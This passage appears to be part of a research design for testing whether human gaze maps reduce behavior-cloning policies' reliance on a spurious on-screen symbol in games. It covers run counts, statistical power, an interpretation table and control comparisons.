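Each policy must be trained on two versions of the data, one where the symbol shows the previous action and one where it shows a random action. The images look alike in both versions, so a difference in results comes from what the symbol predicts, not from its presence on the screen. Training each of the four policies eight times on each version requires 64 training runs per game.

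After training, the researchers would change the symbol in recorded frames that the policies haven't seen and count how often the chosen action changes. They would also let each policy play, since a policy that always takes the same action would pass the first test without having learned to play. If the rate of changed actions has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across training runs, eight runs per method would give a standard error of 3.5 points on the difference between two methods. That would be enough to detect a 10-point difference most of the time.

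| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Recorded gaze lowers reliance on the symbol more than the shuffled and average maps do | Gaze reduced causal confusion |
| All three maps lower it by the same amount | The extra loss did, and the gaze was unnecessary |
| Recorded gaze raises the score but not the resistance to the symbol | The policy plays better in general |

The researchers should try the same number of weights for every gaze method, and as many values of some other setting for BC, such as the strength of its ordinary regularization. They should choose the weights and settings using a different cue from the one in the final test. To claim that the gaze has to be human, they would need to train a policy with motion maps or maps from a vision-language model, and show that recorded gaze reduces reliance on the cue more than those maps do.
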